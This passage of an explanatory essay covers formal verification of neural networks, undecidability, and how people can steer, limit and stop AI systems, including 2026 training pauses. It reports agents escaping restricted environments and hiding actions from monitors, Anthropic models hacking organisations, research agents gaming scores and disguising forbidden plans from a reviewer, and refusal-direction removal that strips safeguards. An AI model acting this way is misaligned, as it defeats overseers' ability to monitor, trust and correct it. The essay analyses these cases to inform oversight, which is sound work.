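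Developers currently give up a good deal of ordinary accuracy to get a proof. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, one network trained to be easy to verify labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0%, the verifier also proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value could alter the correct label. It reached the 1,000-second limit per picture on another 6.6%. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network scored 57.2% and the verifier could prove 35.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored higher both on unaltered pictures and under a standard attack, but its score gives no guarantee against other attacks.

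Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The second-place program, which its developers had written mostly with Claude Opus 4.8 over two months, had no such errors on record. But the organisers often don't know the right answer, so a false claim of proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. They include some problems with known answers for this reason, and hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

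Rounding also makes the running system differ from the one in the proof. Many verifiers prove results for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. If the exact output is very close to a limit, the computed output may cross it. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter condition than they need.

### Language models

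Verifiers can't yet prove much about a complete language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They worked on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, one layer at a time. For each word in a sentence, they drew a region around the numbers representing its synonyms. They then proved limits on how far the sparse features used in interpretability could depart from the model's own activity.

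Such proofs can be combined into one for the whole model only if each layer's possible outputs fit inside the region assumed for the next layer's inputs. At one layer, the assumed region was still about five times too small. Enlarging it loosens the later bounds, so Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining models to make them easier to verify.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also studied GPT-2, in a version with 124 million parameters. Earlier research had given two of its attention heads the same label because both attended to repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head would always attend most to the same word when the numbers representing the words changed very slightly. They succeeded for all 60 test sentences with one head, but for only one sentence with the other. Looking at single inputs had missed this difference.

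But the changes were tiny. Even those four times as large, for which Zhang and colleagues could prove nothing about either head, were only about 7% of the distance to the nearest different word. The regions in the successful proofs contained no other sentence. For results that ran through the whole model, they estimated one error term from samples and doubled it for safety, so those results are less certain than a full proof. DeepSeek's largest model has about 13,000 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2.

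### Programs that no checker can decide

A problem is hard if a correct procedure may take too long, and undecidable if no procedure gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop, is undecidable.

If a checker always answered this question correctly, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D runs forever if the answer is "yes" and stops if it is "no". When D receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker's answer predicts. The checker is wrong about D, so a checker that is always correct can't exist.

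Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in the 1950s. Rice's theorem says that if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Producing harmful output is one such property. For any program P, a programmer can write a second program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints a harmful instruction. The second program prints the instruction exactly when P stops, so a perfect checker for harmful output would solve the halting problem.

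In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply computability theory to a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any person. They assume that such a system would include every program a universal computer can run, and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They argue that strict containment would require simulating this system, and that doing so is impossible both in theory and in practice.

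These results rule out a single checker that is always right about all programs, but a proof about one program is still possible. Anyone can prove that a program which prints "hello" and stops will never print anything else, and Katz and colleagues proved that dozens of networks met particular conditions. A checker may also return "unknown", as competition verifiers do. An operator who runs only programs that the checker has proved safe will reject some safe ones, but a sound checker will never approve a program that breaks the condition.

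Designers can also choose systems for which the question is decidable. For a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, a program can always determine whether any input leads to a forbidden state. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes studying versions of the transformer through simpler models of computation whose limits are well understood.

A fixed neural network is finite too. It performs a set number of operations and then stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise. If each of the digit reader's 784 pixels has 256 possible shades, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images, and a computer could in principle check them all. The same is true of a language model with limited input and output lengths, if the software computes the probabilities in a fixed way. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of just ten tokens. The obstacle to verifying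 such networks is therefore the amount of computation required.

The theorems become more relevant when a language model can write programs and run them without limits on time or memory. Questions about the whole system may then include questions about any program it could write. Limits on time and memory make the system finite again, though it may still be far too large to check.

Some limits are easy to prove without knowing anything about the system they restrict. If separate code reduces any steering angle above 10 degrees to 10 degrees, the vehicle will never receive a larger angle, whatever the network calculates. This weakens the claim that containment requires simulation, at least for conditions that such code can check. The limit doesn't guarantee that the remaining outputs are harmless, since a turn of 5 degrees can also cause a crash.

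Some impossibility results concern training networks rather than checking them. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved that for some problems an accurate and stable network exists, but no algorithm can produce it, however much data or computing power is available. Their summary, *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI*, adds that whether training is possible can depend on the accuracy required. Under suitable assumptions, however, the same researchers could construct provably stable networks for medical imaging.

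### Writing "harmless" and "honest" as conditions

A program can be proved to meet a condition and still be faulty if the condition is wrong. GenProg's faulty sorting program, which always returned an empty list, could be formally proved to produce output that is in order. The complete condition for sorting, which people can write in a line or two, is that the output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input.

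One condition for the ACAS Xu networks required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder was distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. People later decided that the condition was too strict and the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks were designed with a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice.

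For language, even the set of inputs is hard to define. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when users ask. The sentence classifiers in the 2026 competition include one that recognises such questions. To turn this task into a problem for a verifier, its designers took these steps:

1. They collected questions such as "Are you a robot?" and generated variations with the same meaning.
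2. A language model converted each variation into a list of 30 numbers.
3. They drew the smallest box that contained all the variations of one question.
4. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gave the right label to every point in the box.

A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but a user may word the question in a way that falls outside the box, and the box may also contain sentences that mean something else. The proof doesn't cover the model that produced the numbers. It shows only that the classifier recognises the question, not that the chatbot then answers truthfully.

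"Harmless" is even harder to define. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, note that nobody can list every harmful answer, so they rely on an outside check, which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. A list of banned words is easy to define exactly, but it will block some harmless history lessons and allow dangerous advice in ordinary words. A classifier can take more account of meaning, but it is also a learned system and may be wrong on new inputs.

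With such a judge, researchers can prove a minimum probability of harm for a particular prompt. If a search finds two different harmful answers with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001, the total probability of harm is at least 0.0004. This can prove that a model is less safe than its developers require. To prove that it is safe enough, researchers would also have to account for the answers the search didn't find.

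The method also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, nothing added later can make it harmless. This assumption is reasonable for weapon-making instructions, but less so for an answer that states a dangerous medical myth and then explains why it is false.

There are at least two ways to define "honest". If it means that a model never states anything false, the condition requires a correct account of every subject the model might discuss. Such an account is possible for addition but not for most conversation. If it means that the model's statements agree with its own internal information, people need a reliable way to read that information. They also have to decide whether an unintended mismatch, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong account of how it adds, counts as dishonesty.

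Sparse features don't yet provide a firm basis for such a condition. Even after retraining the features to follow GPT-2 more closely, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 when the words of a sentence were replaced with synonyms.

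## Deciding how much control is possible

Proofs cover only conditions that people can write down exactly, so most decisions about using a learned system rest on weaker evidence. Someone making such a decision can ask whether people can steer what the system learns, limit what it does, and correct or stop it in time. A system may allow some of these kinds of control but not others. For example, Thompson could not choose how his circuit told the two tones apart, but he could switch it off at any moment.

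### Control without prediction

A heating controller keeps a room near 20°C without forecasting the weather or knowing who will open a window. Every minute it measures the error *e*, the difference from 20°C, and corrects a share *k* of it. If *d* is the effect of draughts and sunshine during that minute, the next error is

e(t + 1) = (1 − k) · e(t) + d(t)

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and these disturbances never change the temperature by more than 1°C in a minute. The error then settles within 1 / 0.5 = 2°C, whatever order the disturbances come in. The designer needs to know how large they can get, but doesn't have to predict them.

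The controller also needs up-to-date readings. With *k* = 1 and a current reading, it removes the whole error in one step. If each reading is a minute old, the rule becomes e(t + 1) = e(t) − e(t − 1). Two successive errors of 1°C are then followed by errors of 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1°C, and this cycle repeats forever, even without new disturbances. With a larger *k*, the swings grow over time.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) compared people who oversee machines to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he can't sense the position of his limbs. An operator with a working stop switch is just as helpless if information about the machine arrives too late.

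People can therefore rely on correction only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible

If a software agent makes one change per second and a person checks its log every five minutes, it can make 300 changes between checks. If staff can undo them all, fixing a mistake takes some work. But if one change deletes the only copy of a database, stopping the agent afterward won't bring the data back. For actions that can't be undone, people need good grounds to expect that the system won't take them, or they have to block them or make the system wait for permission.

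### Data, objective and fine-tuning

People can steer a system most directly by changing what it learns from, but they first have to know what is wrong. For example, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in some of CoinRun's training levels.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far training can reduce ten known failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, reward hacking, revealing private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received the model's scores on three to five tests. The agent could repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours but never saw the test questions.

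The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test. If a method closes 60% of the gap on one test, 50% on another and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is about 37% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by ignoring a difficult test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

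For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not trained against. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted in staged conversations of up to five turns. Training against a single test did not generalise, which suggests the variety of tests mattered.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck.

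In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. That is a high score for so little data, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

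These methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a serious gap given what models can learn from reward hacking. They also chose failures that existing tests can measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that when results are hard to check, automated research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust a model that was not aligned.

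### Steering internal activations

Developers can also change a model's internal activity while it runs, leaving its weights alone. In the simplest version, they add a multiple of a chosen direction *r* to the activity *h*:

h′ = h + c · r

They can find *r* by subtracting the model's average activity on one kind of prompt from its average on another. A positive *c* strengthens the behaviour linked to that direction, and a negative one weakens it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports such a direction for refusing requests in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. The method therefore gives control to anyone with access to the model's internals, including people who want to remove its safeguards. In Chen and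 colleagues' experiments, the agents combined edits to this direction with fine-tuning to make a model resist jailbreaks.

Steering can have side effects because directions overlap. In the earlier example of three features sharing two units, adding 1 in the direction of feature A lowers the reading for feature B by 0.5. A similar side effect may have occurred in the blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

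### Permissions, approval and withdrawal

Limiting a model's permissions can work whatever the model has learned. An agent that has no access to a payment system can't send money through it. But these limits are usually enforced by software, which has flaws. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

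However, outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it needs about 20% as much as the models being monitored, according to Profile's Russian-language report, *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

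Human approval adds a check before an action takes effect, but people can review only a limited number of actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take over eight hours. If only 20 actions need approval, the reviews take ten minutes, but somebody has to decide correctly which actions need it.

Chen and colleagues' agents produced too many methods for people to inspect by rerunning them, so another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 approved the code before it was scored. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it made training data that copied the format of a test, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some cases fit more than one group). Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for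 its failure. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for agents that are.

Developers can also give people time by delaying the use of a new system. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

Developers can also withdraw a system or decide not to release it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. This works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. Developers can also act earlier by postponing training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's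 reason, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). News reports differ on whether Anthropic also paused releases. Scripps News says it did, but Mathur describes only a delay in training.

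These pauses were voluntary and short. Amodei called stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable" in an essay quoted by KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use and release of models when the risks are unacceptable.

### Wiener and Samuel

The dispute over whether people can control learning machines began long before language models. Wiener rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore always interfere. His main example was a checkers program that learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but thought they might do so only after it had finished.

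Wiener feared that a fast machine would pursue a badly chosen goal before anyone could intervene. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine trained on war games might win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

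Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Its apparent intentions, he says, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

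Samuel was right that Wiener overstated his example. Wiener said that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, but a programmer who loses at checkers can still switch off the computer. Samuel also kept the responsibility with the people who choose the objective and decide to run the machine.

But Samuel's argument doesn't resolve Wiener's concern about speed and badly chosen goals. The bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will of its own. The CoinRun agent's behaviour also followed from its makers' rules, as Samuel's account requires, yet it wasn't what they wanted. Knowing that a behaviour follows from the programmer's rules doesn't help anyone notice it in time.

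Samuel (1981), in draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and objected to blaming computers for human failings. The two men agreed more than this suggests, since Wiener's examples are also about human failings. By 1981, experience seemed to favour Samuel, but few machines of that time could act on outside systems faster than people could follow, as some could in 2026. KTVU lists several incidents from that year, including the hacking of three organisations by Anthropic's models, which the company discovered when it later reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. This is close to what Wiener feared, since people understood the behaviour only after it was over.

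### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI. He distinguishes four kinds of control, which Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI* illustrates with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
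| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Decides for itself what is best for the passenger, without waiting for a command |

In each successive row of the table, the car relies more on its own judgment and less on the passenger's decisions. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both safety and full control. He also describes a paradox of explicit control, in which a system ordered to disobey can't carry out the order, whatever it does.

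The paradox proves little, because nobody needs a system to carry out impossible commands, and the ISO/IEC standard on controllability covers only feasible instructions. The trade-off is more serious, but people can delegate a decision and keep the power to take it back. A taxi passenger, for example, leaves the route to the driver but can still ask to get out. Yampolskiy's argument therefore applies most strongly to a system that could prevent people from taking back control, or whose actions they couldn't understand soon enough to know they wanted to take it back.

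A later version of Yampolskiy's paper includes the objection that calling a problem unsolvable is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of. The undecidability results don't justify such a claim, because people can still choose to use only systems they can check.

Yampolskiy's argument that small risks accumulate is better. If a system has a 1% chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance over a century is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Partial control may be enough for a system that can fail and recover many times, but not for one whose first serious failure is irreversible. This is a strong reason not to put a system in that position, but it doesn't show that all advanced AI will be in it.

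### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish a system's abilities from its power, and argue that people can control a capable system without outthinking it, by restricting its access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They expect a growing share of human work to be this kind of supervision.

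Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model safe by training alone. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether that person is a marketer or a criminal, so much of the protection has to come from the systems around the model, such as email filters.

The incidents of 2026 are the hardest evidence for them to explain. Several happened during companies' own tests, so slow adoption elsewhere gave no protection. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Commercial pressure can also discourage caution. Mathur reports Amodei as saying that six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

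Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that configuration errors and unpatched software are ordinary security problems with ordinary remedies. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and OpenAI resumed training after making repairs. This reply is reasonable as long as people can find and repair flaws faster than agents can exploit them. The incidents still weaken the expectation that companies will have adequate controls before they need them, though they don't show that control is impossible.

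### An antenna and an agent

Suppose one team must decide whether to launch an evolved antenna, and another must decide whether to let a language-model agent maintain a company's customer database.

| | Evolved antenna | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can people steer what the search finds? | Yes, by putting the requirements into the score | Partly, since training reduces known failures |
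| Can they limit what it does? | It takes no actions of its own | Yes, as long as its permissions hold |
| Can they correct or stop it in time? | Only before launch | Yes, if they notice in time and can undo the change |
| Evidence before use | Measurements of the finished antenna | Trials on a sample of tasks |

The engineers can't undo the antenna's launch, so they have to predict how it will perform. They can do this because the antenna doesn't learn, and because they can measure it before the launch in every direction and at every frequency it has to cover.

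The agent's team can't measure everything that matters, because new requests will keep arriving. Suppose the agent has passed 3,000 independent trials without a failure, so its failure rate is probably no more than 1 in 1,000. If it makes 200 changes a day, it could still make a bad one every five days. The team should therefore sort the changes by how much harm a mistake could do. If staff can reverse 190 of them from a log, the agent can make those by itself. The other 10, such as permanent deletions, can wait for a person to review them, which takes 50 minutes a day at five minutes each.

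The trials don't cover an attacker who hides instructions in a customer's message, so the team also has to consider the worst the agent could do with its permissions if someone misled it completely. If that would be unacceptable, the team should reduce the agent's access. It also needs a way to revoke access without relying on the agent's cooperation.

### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act applies similar reasoning to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or operate critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. The Act also warns against automation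 bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act, oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but nobody is required to predict every output. Whether these rules cover the agent above would depend on its use. Keeping addresses up to date would probably not count as high-risk, but ranking job applicants would.

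These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.
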